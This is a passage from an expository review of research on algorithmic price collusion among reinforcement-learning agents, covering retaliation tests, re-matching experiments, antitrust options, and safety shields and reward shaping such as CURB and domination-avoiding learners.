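Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested all five on the same agents. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million rounds each and then froze the policies. The average collusion index was 0.668. The forced cut produced the familiar pattern, with the rival's price falling in 1,013 pairs and both prices returning to their old path in 1,006, after fewer than five rounds on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. It raised profit by 0.035 in the first round but reduced discounted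 profit afterwards by 0.208.

### Responses to a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars, even though an agent that raises its price loses customers to its rival and so gives the rival no obvious reason to retaliate. They add that agents sometimes settle on an outcome worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from it.

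Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the first result by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. The rival's price fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and then recovered as it had after a cut. So the rival's response does not show whether the other agent tried to take customers or gave them away.

This makes the agents look unlike a human cartel, but they may still be punishing each other. A win-stay, lose-shift agent also reacts to any mismatch in prices, and its strategy is part of a subgame-perfect scheme. Epivent and Lambin accept that agents can punish a price rise in equilibrium.

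### Why prices always come back

A frozen agent always charges the same price after a given pair of prices, so two frozen agents move from each of the 225 states to exactly one next state. Because the number of states is finite, they must eventually revisit one, and from then on they repeat the same sequence forever. That sequence, called an attractor, may be a single pair of prices or a cycle.

In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every state led to the same attractor, so these pairs return to their usual prices after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance. To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs with random numbers in their Q-tables.

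| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Training makes the return faster and almost certain. But agents with random tables also return most of the time, so recovery alone is weak evidence that agents have learned to restore cooperation.

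Calvano and colleagues reported much the same property in 2020. In 92% of their sessions, the agents reached their long-run prices from every possible state, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents had learned to resume cooperation after any deviation. They also noted that after a small price cut, both agents cut further before recovering, and they thought a system simply drifting back to rest would be unlikely to do this. However, two lookup tables can jump from any state to any other, so prices could return mechanically without returning smoothly.

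Having a single attractor is not evidence against punishment either. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents reach joint high prices from all four states within two rounds, yet each punishes the other for cutting its price. The result means that the recovery is not evidence of a punishment scheme, but such a scheme may still exist.

### Facing an opponent that really punishes

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 frozen agents with a scripted GRIM player, which responds to undercutting with permanent punishment. They started both at a cooperative price, because GRIM would treat most random starting prices as a defection and charge the Nash price from the outset. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents undercut GRIM and set off the punishment, though an agent that understood retaliation might be expected to keep its price high. Against nine scripted opponents, the average collusion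 index was only 0.155, and it was no higher than 0.22 even against a firm that always charged the monopoly price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But an agent that punished every departure from its own pair's prices would also cut its price if the test started at different prices. The result shows that the agents cannot recognise an unfamiliar offer to cooperate, which is a different skill from punishing a familiar partner.

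They also correlated each agent's response to its rival's last price with the single-round best reply. The correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. These correlations are little evidence for or against punishment, since a punishing strategy is not meant to follow the single-round best reply. They do fit the paper's description of the policy tables, where prices are scattered without visible order except at the pair's usual prices.

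A table with one round of memory is large enough to hold a punishment rule, so its size does not explain why the agents fail to punish each other. As a control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in a table of the same size. One charges the Nash price for as long as the rival undercuts, then ends the punishment. The other charges the Nash price forever once the rival has undercut, using its own last price as the record that punishment has begun. Both worked as intended in the simulated market.

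### The most profitable deviation

The forced cut tests only one of the many ways an agent can depart from the usual prices. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel showed in *Artificial Collusion* (2026), according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that the drop and recovery can come from strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a reward-punishment scheme. A proper test would have to check every deviation. They did this by listing all the possibilities in a game with two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many to list.

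Freezing one agent makes the problem manageable. If the partner always charges b(s) in state s, the other agent faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, and the value of its best plan satisfies

V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, b(s)) + γ V(p, b(s)) ]

Here π(p, b(s)) is the profit from charging p, and the pair (p, b(s)) is also the next state. Standard dynamic programming solves these equations exactly and accounts for all the partner's later reactions.

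The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and only one pair consisted of two such agents. This test gives the paper's clearest evidence against a full punishment scheme, because the gain would be zero in any Nash equilibrium, subgame-perfect or not.

The plans must often do more than undercut the partner's price. If both agents charged 1.78 and the partner never reacted, undercutting in every round would raise an agent's profit by only about 10%, from 0.323 to 0.355. A larger gain is possible only if the agent leads its partner to charge more, or if the pair's prices were unusually high or unequal to begin with. For example, an agent might accept a round of low prices to reach a state in which the partner's table happens to contain a high price.

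These findings seem to conflict with the 2020 article, in which Calvano and colleagues found that both agents were playing a best reply at their usual prices in about half of the sessions. The average loss from not playing a best reply was 0.2%, and they concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2% as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned policy. On that reading, the two results can both be true, because small improvements add up. With γ = 0.95, an improvement made in every round is worth 20 times as much as a single improvement, so a plan in which each step adds 0.9% to the agent's discounted profit gains about 18%. Calvano and colleagues also report an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 states, most of which the agents never visit at their usual prices, and say that the agents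 very rarely reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Training length also explains part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had restarted their agents from random prices every 10,000 rounds and stopped them after a fixed time. When they trained five more pairs under the 2020 rules, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to say how much further it would fall with other settings.

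### What the agents had a chance to learn

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also attribute the high prices to fading exploration, which leaves profitable deviations untried. They suggest calling the outcome a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything it observes and wrong only about what it never tests.

The way these agents explore suggests a somewhat larger role for retaliation. Late in training, an agent occasionally picks one random price and then returns to its learned policy, because two random choices in a row are very rare. This is almost exactly the deviation in the forced-cut test. The agents therefore did try single cuts, which usually lost money because the partner's price fell afterwards. Retaliation could have helped to hold prices up during learning even though a longer plan would have beaten it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's account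 is consistent with this, since they call the deterrence incomplete and do not claim that it has no effect on simple deviations.

Two other results from 2020 suggest that retaliation plays a role. Agents without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. The profit gain also fell from over 80% to 16% when γ was lowered to 0.35, a level at which even a permanent return to Nash prices would not deter an agent from undercutting the monopoly price. If the high prices were purely a failure to explore, memory and patience should matter less. However, the profit gain rose a little as γ fell further, which Calvano and colleagues think happened because γ also affects how fast the agents learn.

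Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their explanation by giving the agents more prices to choose from while keeping the training time fixed. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They expected this because the same amount of exploration had to cover more states. But a table for 200 prices has eight million entries and the agents trained for only two million rounds, so most entries were never updated. Those agents had hardly been trained, so their lower prices are weak evidence of how trained agents behave. In the 2020 experiments, which ran until the policies stopped changing, agents with 100 prices still reached a profit gain of 70%.

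### Changing partners

An agent that had learned a general rule for rewarding and punishing rivals should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took agents from separate training runs, matched them at random 2,000 times and let them play without further learning. The average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs charged less than the Nash price.

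If both firms charge the same price, these values correspond to profit gains of about 86% and 21%. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same drop, from 85% to about 20%, when they re-matched their own agents, and described the coordination as almost completely specific to the pair. They let the new pairs keep learning, and the pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

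Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn ran the test without learning in 2022, in a market with 20 prices. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, the re-matched agents returned to Nash prices on average, which Eschenbaum and his co-authors attributed to overfitting to the training partner. Collusion survived a change of partner when each agent could remember only its own last price. Such an agent cannot see whether its rival has cut its price, so retaliation against the rival could not have supported the high prices that best survived re-matching.

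A collapse after re-matching could simply result from different target prices. Two firms that each punish departures from their own target will punish each other if one's target is 1.78 and the other's is 1.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by matching agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, and the index still fell to 0.138. This figure is an average over all 225 starting states, so it mainly measures whether a new pair can reach high prices from other states. Two GRIM players with the same target would also fail to do so from nearly every starting state. The re-matching therefore shows that returning to high prices depends on the two agents having trained together, whether or not the way they return is called punishment.

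### Retaliation in actor-critic agents

The audit covers only tabular Q-learners in one market. When Frick's soft actor-critic agents learn about one price, they also update their estimates for nearby prices, so they may respond less haphazardly to unusual prices.

In the runs that passed his forced-cut test, the rival punished for one round, and the two agents then matched each other's prices step by step on the way back up. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when made once, 83% were still unprofitable when repeated for five rounds. In a run that he examined closely, the agents had two attractors. They returned to high prices after a small disturbance, but after a large one they moved to prices near the Nash level and stayed there. Where prices settled therefore depended on the disturbance, whereas a pair with a single attractor would return to the same prices each time.

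Frick's pass rate of 36% is limited evidence that his agents learned to punish, because the rate was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. Near that level, an agent's best reply is almost the same as the price it already charges, so a forced cut gains or loses almost nothing and many agents pass without having learned to punish. The average response also includes only the runs that passed. Frick tested one-round cuts to many prices and five-round cuts to one price, but he did not calculate the most profitable pricing plan against each partner. That calculation, adapted to continuous prices, would show whether his agents are harder to exploit than the Q-learners.

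### What antitrust law could test

Antitrust law usually targets explicit agreements between competitors. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities have been lenient towards tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, partly because people find it hard to achieve. The simulated agents don't communicate and aren't instructed to collude, so a rule against agreements would not cover them even if every claim about punishment were true. Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) raises the same concern, having found collusive equilibria among Q-learners that take turns setting prices.

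One response is to make the algorithm's behaviour the offence. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues (2020) called for competition policy to change to deal with pricing rules that firms neither intended nor knew about. The longer article from the same year suggests that authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they cannot do with a human manager.

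The 2026 audit makes such a test harder to design. A forced price cut would flag agents whose partners could profitably exploit them, which is not how economists usually picture a cartel. One firm's software might charge nearly competitive prices when tested with a new partner, even if it charges high prices in the market where it learned. A ban on retaliation would also miss agents that keep prices high without it. Checking whether the software uses rivals' prices as an input is not enough either. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found agents that ignore their rivals' actions and instead punish themselves after cutting their own prices.

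*Artificial Collusion* advises authorities not to be overly suspicious yet, except where firms use software to run a cartel or write it with collusive intent. In the experiments, both firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the paper considers does better. Den Boer and his co-authors think real firms would need an explicit agreement to arrange all this. If they are right, existing law covers the important cases, and investigators would find the evidence in how the firms chose their software. Bichler and colleagues mention that some states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly.

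Xavier Lambin goes further and argues that mistaking these patterns for real punishment has led to misguided policy advice. He favours acting directly against prices above the competitive level. That would protect customers whatever keeps the prices up, but an authority would need to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate it in the logit market because they chose the costs and the demand formula, whereas an authority would have to estimate both.

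Another option is to break up the pairs, for example by encouraging new firms to enter or by requiring firms to retrain their software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that this would lower prices immediately if the agents had stopped learning. In the 2020 study, re-matched agents that kept learning were colluding again after tens of thousands of rounds. If prices change once an hour, 10,000 rounds take more than a year, so even a temporary disruption could save customers a lot of money. If prices change every minute, they take about a week.

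## Adding safety rules to the learning agents

Antitrust law acts on firms from outside, but a designer can also build safety rules into the agents by restricting their actions or changing their rewards. How much protection these rules give depends on what counts as a safety violation.

### Three kinds of violation

"Violation" can mean that an agent broke a stated rule, that the players reached an inefficient outcome, or that someone outside the game was harmed, and each can happen without the other two.

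Suppose the rule in the stag hunt is never to hunt alone. Two agents that always forage follow the rule and harm nobody else, but each gets 1 instead of the 4 they could get by hunting together.

Suppose the rule in chicken is to stop at a red light, and one driver always goes straight while the other has learned to yield. The first driver keeps breaking the rule, but the two never crash, and neither could do better without the other doing worse.

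The kettle shops that both charge 20 break no rule against price agreements, because they have made no agreement. Their combined profit is as high as it can be, and only the customers are worse off.

### Limits on average cost

One way to state a rule formally is a constrained Markov game, in which each agent has a cost function c as well as a reward function. Agent i tries to maximise its reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within a limit:

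E[ c_i(s₀, a₀) + γ c_i(s₁, a₁) + γ² c_i(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d_i

In chicken, the cost could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 allows an average of one crash in 1,000 rounds. Because the cost depends on the joint action, whether an agent stays within its limit can depend on its partner. A driver who always goes straight stays within the limit if the partner always yields, but exceeds it if the partner also always goes straight. The limit doesn't determine which driver should yield, and it protects people outside the game only if the designer includes their losses in the cost.

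### How a logic shield works

A shield acts on each choice an agent makes rather than on an average. Early shields blocked unsafe actions outright. Yang, Marra and De Raedt (2023) introduced probabilistic logic shields for single agents, which make an action less likely the riskier it is. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) applied these shields to independent learners that play together.

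At each step, the agent's network produces a probability π(a | s) for every action. Sensors supply the facts that the rule needs, such as whether the stag is next to the agent. A short program in ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities, then calculates how likely each action is to be safe. The shield multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

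π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

Here P(safe | s) is the sum of P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) over all actions. The agent draws its action from π⁺.

For example, an unshielded agent might hunt with probability 0.3 and forage with probability 0.7, while the program gives hunting a 0.9 chance of being safe and foraging a 0.2 chance. The products are 0.27 and 0.14, so the shielded agent hunts with probability 0.27/0.41, or 66%. If the program gave foraging no chance of being safe, the agent would always hunt. During training, the agent also receives a penalty of −log P(safe), which grows as its policy becomes less safe.

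Chatterji and Acar prove that shielded agents are at least as safe as the same agents without shields. In the example, the chance of a safe action rises from 41% to 66%. The guarantee holds on average, not at every step, and "safe" means only what each agent's own program defines as safe.

### Shields in the stag hunt

In the mixed equilibrium of their stag hunt, each agent hunts stag 60% of the time and averages a payoff of 2.6. These figures and the returns they report imply payoffs of R = 5, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 2, so q* is 60% and hare is risk-dominant. They trained PPO agents with no shield, with a shield that forbids hare, and with a shield that steers the agents towards the mixed equilibrium. The table gives averages over five training runs.

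| Agents | Return per round | Probability of hunting | Violations of "never forage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.99 | 1% | 99% |
| Shield forbids hare | 5.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Shield for the mixed equilibrium | 2.63 | 58% | 42% |

The unshielded agents settled on hare, as expected, since they start near 50% and q* is 60%. The last column uses the paper's measure, which treats foraging as the unsafe action in all three cases. The agents in the last row therefore score badly even though they roughly follow their own shield. Their rule also lowers their payoffs, because two agents that follow it exactly each hunt alone in 24% of rounds.

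The mixed-equilibrium shield cannot work as printed. It compares the agent's last 50 choices with a target of 60% hunting and 40% foraging, and rates each action as unsafe in proportion to its gap from the target. With only two actions, the gaps are always equal. An agent that has hunted 80% of the time is 20 points over the hunting target and 20 points under the foraging target, so both actions get the same safety value and the formula leaves the policy unchanged. Since the agents did move to about 60% hunting, the code presumably penalises only the action the agent has overused.

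Chatterji and Acar present shields as a way of selecting an equilibrium. The shield that forbids hare does get the agents to the better equilibrium, but only because the designer already knew which one was better and removed the other option. With hare forbidden, an agent hunts stag whatever its network outputs, so it learns nothing from its rewards about which to choose. Chatterji and Acar report no test with the shield removed, which would show whether the agents had learned to hunt stag or did so only because they had no alternative.

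A shield can also keep agents from playing the standard solution of a game. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot grow or to stop and take slightly more than half of it. Reasoning back from the last turn gives the standard solution, in which the first player stops immediately. With a shield that forbade stopping, both agents continued to the end, for a return of 100.5, compared with about 43 for PPO agents without a shield. In this version, stopping at the last turn also gives 100.5 and stopping earlier gives less, so an agent gains nothing by stopping if its partner always continues.

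A designer who knows the payoff table can see which action to require. In chicken, which Chatterji and Acar did not test, a shield that makes both drivers swerve prevents every crash. But the shield must stay on, because each driver would gain by going straight while the other swerves. A shared rule that lets one driver through, such as giving way to the driver on the right, needs a sensor that distinguishes the two drivers. In pricing, a shield could forbid prices above the competitive level, but its designer would first have to know that level.

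### Shields on a grid

Forbidding one action is not enough when hunting takes several steps. Chatterji and Acar built a version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt with two agents, one stag and two plants on a 5-by-5 grid. An episode lasts 200 steps. Each agent gets 10 for a joint catch, 2 for a plant and −2 for attacking the stag alone. The stag stays still until an agent attacks it and then reappears elsewhere.

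Their weak shield applies only when both agents are next to the stag, and its rule is that they attack. The strong shield adds the rule that each agent walks towards the stag and waits beside it until the other arrives. The table adds up both agents' counts, so a joint catch counts twice.

| Agents | Plants | Stags | Attacks alone | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16 |
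| Weak shield | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
| Strong shield | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The agents with shields hunted far more than those without, so they attacked alone at least twice as often, even though their average safety scores were 0.96 and 0.95. The failure rate per attempt fell from 98% without a shield to 53% with the weak shield and 13% with the strong one. A designer whose rule was "never attack alone" would still have concluded that the shields made the agents less safe.

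The strong shield's rules already contain most of a hunting plan, so its agents also avoid the discovery problem that Yasir and colleagues' agents had. This may be a sensible use of the designer's knowledge, but a designer who can write such a plan has less need for learning.

### When only some agents have shields

In a two-player stag hunt, shielding one agent can be enough because its partner learns to hunt the stag too, as it did with one sufficiently prosocial agent. In chicken, however, if a shield makes one driver swerve, an unshielded partner learns to go straight every time, so the shielded driver loses every round.

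Chatterji and Acar tested partial shielding in a public goods game with five players. Each player may pay coins into a pot, which the game multiplies by a random number and divides equally. When the multiplier averages between 1 and 5, the group gains if everyone pays, but each player gains by holding back. Some of the agents had a shield that made them always pay. In this range, groups with more shielded agents cooperated more and earned higher rewards.

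They also tried an average multiplier of 0.5, so each coin paid in returned only half a coin to the group on average. The shielded agents kept paying in, as their rule required, and average rewards fell as the number of shielded agents rose.

Much of the influence on unshielded agents depended on how the agents learned. It was strongest when all five used the same network, because training the shielded agents then also changed the others. With the multiplier at 0.5, this led unshielded agents to pay in at their own expense. In a five-agent version of the grid stag hunt, more shields led to more joint catches under every training method, and the effect was again largest when agents shared the whole network. Without shields, agents that shared the whole network did worst. The results for shared networks could apply to one company's fleet of robots, but not to competing firms, which don't share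 networks.

### Rewarding a whole episode

Some goals concern a sequence of events, such as hunting together and then continuing to coordinate. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) let a designer write each agent's goal in a temporal logic, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". The designer also states how often the agent must achieve the goal.

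Software turns the goal into an automaton, a small machine whose state records progress so far, such as whether both agents hunted in the last round. The agent sees this state as part of its observation. At the end of the episode, it receives a reward of 1 if it achieved the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the probability of success.

In their repeated stag hunt of 20 rounds, the goal "sustained stag" requires both agents to hunt in two consecutive rounds and then choose the same action as each other in every later round. The best agent achieved it in every test episode, and retraining either agent alone brought no improvement. However, a pair that hunted twice in a row and then foraged together for the rest of the episode would also meet the goal as worded.

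We can learn little from this success about the original risk of hunting alone, because the goal replaced the usual payoffs and a failed hunt carried no penalty in itself. The learning method, Nash-Q, also helped. It calculated equilibria of a payoff table for each state and chose the one with the highest total value when there were several. The designers had built in the preference for the better equilibrium, as with the shield that forbids hare. Nash-Q also needs a lot of computation, and in the other seven tasks it had not finished after 96 hours.

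The "safe harvest" goal, tested in an apple-gathering environment from Melting Pot, requires a player to collect an apple and never be hit by another player's beam. The best agent did this in 81.7% of episodes, and the requirement was 80%. With 1,000 test episodes in each run, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the result is inconclusive by the paper's standard. When Adalat and colleagues retrained the agents one at a time, the improvements in their success rates added up to 0.206, so the agents were not close to an equilibrium. The goal also protects only the player who has it, and that player could satisfy it by hitting everyone else first.

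Sometimes no amount of training can satisfy the rule. In a pursuit game, Adalat and colleagues required a guard to catch an intruder at least 30% of the time. Against an intruder doing its best to escape, the guard can guarantee a catch rate of only about 13%. They calculate that the rate cannot exceed about 18% when both agents are within 0.05 of a best reply.

### Penalising responses to a rival

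In pricing, the designer wants to prevent cooperation, and high prices break no rule in the agents' own rewards. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose to add one. Their method, CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection), fines an agent for behaving differently after its rival defects. Agent j's reward becomes

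r̃_j = r_j − λ · TV( π_j(· | rival defected), π_j(· | rival cooperated) )

The total variation distance TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between each price's two probabilities. It is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both cases and 1 if no price appears in both. An agent that always answers a price cut with 1.54 and otherwise charges 1.78 pays the full fine λ. In the experiments, a rival's price counts as a defection if it is below the median of recent prices, and the algorithm uses the last 500 rounds to estimate TV.

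The other component, belief injection, adds five made-up rounds to each agent's experience every 100 rounds. In these made-up rounds, the agent undercuts a cooperative rival and earns the profit that this would bring.

In the standard duopoly, Q-learners without CURB reached an average profit gain of 88%. With a fine of λ = 0.2, the gain was 0.3%, and both agents charged almost exactly the Nash price. A fine of 0.05 had little effect, and a fine of 0.1 worked partly. With three firms, a fine of 0.5 brought the gain close to zero. The same fine eliminated the gain in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and overproducing counts as defection. An earlier proposal, giving the agents noisy information about each other, only reduced the gain. CURB also lowered prices substantially when the agents used deep Q-networks instead of tables.

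Sivachandran and Paleja also offer a guarantee. It covers two agents with policies that don't change over time, a finite set of actions and a sufficiently accurate test for defection. It concerns end points of learning at which the agents follow a simple penal code, the kind of subgame-perfect punishment scheme that Abreu described. If λ is greater than

λ* = (r_max − r_min) / (ε* − 2α)

then at any such end point neither agent punishes the other. Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest payoffs, α is the error rate of the defection test, and ε* is the smallest distance TV that a working punishment can produce.

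None of the experiments satisfies this condition, because the largest fine was 0.5 and λ* is at least about 1. The experiments measure profit in units of the monopoly profit, so r_max − r_min is about 1 in the standard duopoly. Since ε* cannot exceed 1, this gives the lower bound on λ*. If the punishment is a permanent return from the monopoly price to the Nash price, λ* is about 3, and it is higher for shorter punishments.

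The proof also has a gap. The fine depends on the agent's whole policy, so in any given round it is the same whatever price the agent charges. Subtracting it therefore doesn't change how the agent ranks prices, as Sivachandran and Paleja note in the proof. They then assume that Q-learning would find any policy that avoids the fine and earns more overall. But a Q-learner only compares prices, so it can't detect that a different policy would carry a smaller fine. Two agents in a punishment equilibrium could therefore stay there at any λ.

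CURB may also work in practice because its fines make agents explore. A Q-learner updates only the entry for the price it has just charged, so a new fine lowers that entry relative to the others. The agent then tries other prices, which agents with fading exploration otherwise fail to do. A test with fines of the same size that did not depend on the rival's behaviour would help separate the two explanations.

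### If high prices don't rest on punishment

Sivachandran and Paleja assume in their model that colluding Q-learners follow a penal code. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso undermines this assumption. A penal code requires both agents to play best replies, and they did so in only one of the 1,024 pairs audited. Even a sound version of the theorem would therefore apply to almost none of those pairs.

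Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that removing punishment might leave two agents that always charge the monopoly price, so they added belief injection. With λ = 0.2, the fine alone only partly reduced the profit gain, and belief injection alone had hardly any effect. The weak effect of belief injection suggests that a lack of experience with price cuts does not fully explain the high prices. An invented round shows the agent the immediate profit from a cut, but the agent still bases its estimates of what follows on how its real rival responds. This fits the earlier evidence that retaliation helped keep prices high during learning.

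Memoryless agents cannot respond to a rival's last price, but they can still reach high prices through correlated experiments. Their fine would be zero if it were calculated from exact probabilities, but the estimate from recent rounds could be high. Suppose two such agents both charge a high price for 300 rounds and then a low one for 200. Each agent's low prices almost always follow a low price from its rival, so the measured distance is close to 1 even though neither agent responded to the other.

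For the same reason, CURB can penalise ordinary competition. In the logit market, a competitive firm also lowers its price after a rival's price cut, because that is its best reply. The fine disappears once both agents settle at the Nash price, but real costs and demand keep changing, and firms that adjust their prices in response would keep paying it. Firms would also have little reason to adopt CURB voluntarily, since it lowered each firm's profit by about 31% in the main experiment.

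### Agents that avoid dominated prices

A regulator could restrict firms' choice of learning algorithms instead of changing the rewards. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a broad class of algorithms that end up near the Nash price when they play each other.

An action is δ-dominated if a single other action would have done strictly better in all but a fraction δ of past rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that the agent eventually plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds. This must hold whatever the other players do.

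If every player in a finite game uses such an agent, the agents almost stop playing any action that repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions would remove. Bichler and colleagues used the same elimination for mean-based algorithms. Nisan and Zerah's condition is weaker because an agent has to avoid only actions that have almost always done worse than some alternative, not every action with a worse average.

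For pricing, the theorem requires two domination-avoiding agents, a symmetric logit duopoly and a price grid that extends above and below the Nash price. In the long run, almost all the prices they set are within two grid steps of the Nash price. On the usual grid of 15 prices, this allows a price of up to 1.54, which corresponds to a collusion index of about 16%. The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

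Besides mean-based algorithms, the class includes those that minimise internal regret. An agent's internal regret is the profit it lost by not charging some other price every time it charged a particular one. Minimising external regret, the profit lost by not charging the best single price throughout, is not enough. Nisan and Zerah show this in a market with a Nash price of 2 where customers always buy from one of the two firms. Suppose both firms charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, and their prices match in every round. Each averages about 9.95 per round, while the best single price would have earned about 9.92, so neither firm has any external regret. But in the rounds when they charged 10, each would have earned about 7 instead of 5 by charging 8, and an algorithm that minimises internal regret would learn to make that change.

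An agent with memory can still belong to the class of domination-avoiding agents, for example if it runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each pair of past prices. The Q-learners from the 2020 experiments are outside the class because they value future profit, and so may keep a high price even when a lower one would earn more in every round. A regulator who required domination avoidance would in effect ban this kind of foresight.

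The ban would have drawbacks in other games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns less in the current round, so domination-avoiding agents end up defecting even if they remember what their partner did. In the stag hunt and chicken, neither action is dominated, so the theorem doesn't rule out joint foraging or crashes. The pricing result also depends on both firms complying. Nisan and Zerah cite 2024 work by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and co-authors, who found high prices in several cases where only one of the two agents minimised regret.

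## What carries over to other partners, other games and language models

Nisan and Zerah's guarantee requires both firms to use suitable algorithms, but a firm can rarely choose its rival's software. Other findings about learning agents also depend on the partner, the game and the kind of agent tested. A pricing agent may not keep its prices high against a rival it did not train against. Training on one game may help or harm an agent in another. A language model that reads a description of a game and answers at once may not behave like an agent that has played the game a million times.

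Changing only one of these can overturn a result. The pricing agents lost most of their profit gain when they were re-matched with new partners, even though the market and the algorithm stayed the same.

### Pricing against an unfamiliar rival

In the re-matching tests, researchers paired the agents at random. A real firm would choose its software with likely rivals in mind and could let it keep learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, model this choice as a game in which two designers each pick a type of trained pricing policy and a learning rate. Their agents compete in the logit duopoly for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, as they can on Amazon.

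Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, much as in the 2020 experiments, and gave each of the 1,000 policies two scores. One was how much the policy earned with its training partner, and the other was how much it earned against a rival that played the best reply to it. They then picked out three types:

- "Less colluding" policies earn relatively little with their training partner.
- "Colluding" policies earn a lot with their training partner but do badly against the best reply.
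- "Robust colluding" policies do well on both scores.

Designers could also choose an untrained policy with random values. No agent ever met its own training partner.

Colluding policies did better with a high learning rate, which lets them change before a rival has exploited them for long. Robust policies did better with a low learning rate, because fast learning can spoil a policy that already works.

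When both firms had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both designers chose a colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5, and their agents reached a profit gain of about 70%. In another equilibrium, the designers randomised between that policy and robust policies, and the gain was about 50%. If both firms charge the same price, these gains correspond to prices of about 1.70 and 1.62, or collusion indices of about 50% and 33%. The lower gain is not far above the 40% that agents pricing at random reached in Frick's version of this market.

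Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80% with little or no further learning. Luo and colleagues suggest investigators could treat this pattern as a possible sign that firms had coordinated beforehand.

Collusion also depended on the profits the agents expected at the start. Before each match, the researchers rescaled the Q-tables so that the highest entries matched the value of either lasting collusion or lasting competition. With γ = 0.95, a firm that earns the monopoly profit forever receives a discounted total of about 6.7, compared with 4.5 at the Nash price. An agent that expects 6.7 but earns competitive profits lowers the entry for its current price and tries another. This probably explains why optimistic agents reached high prices without a familiar partner. When designers could also choose a starting point halfway between the two, they preferred robust policies with the lower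 expectations, and the agents colluded less. Shortening the match to 3,000 rounds also favoured robust policies and reduced collusion.

High prices did not last when one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. The low-cost firm always chose a less colluding policy because it could profit by undercutting, while the other chose colluding or robust policies with slow learning. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of about 76% when costs differed by a factor of two, but they gave both agents the same learning settings, which a designer with a cost advantage would apparently not choose.

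Pairs of trained UCB agents colluded more than pairs of Q-learners, but the UCB agents were easier to exploit. Even an untrained Q-learner was a good response to most UCB policies, although most trained Q-learners could exploit it. A firm that expected a UCB rival would therefore have reason to switch algorithms. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, pairs of different algorithms almost always ended near the Nash price.

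These equilibria hold only among the few options the designers had, and each designer knew the other firm's costs. Within those limits, the study weakens the argument that collusion between Q-learners requires firms to agree on their settings. It does not show that the agents had learned to punish each other. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the pretrained pairs, which agrees with the 2026 audit.

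### Training on one game and testing on another

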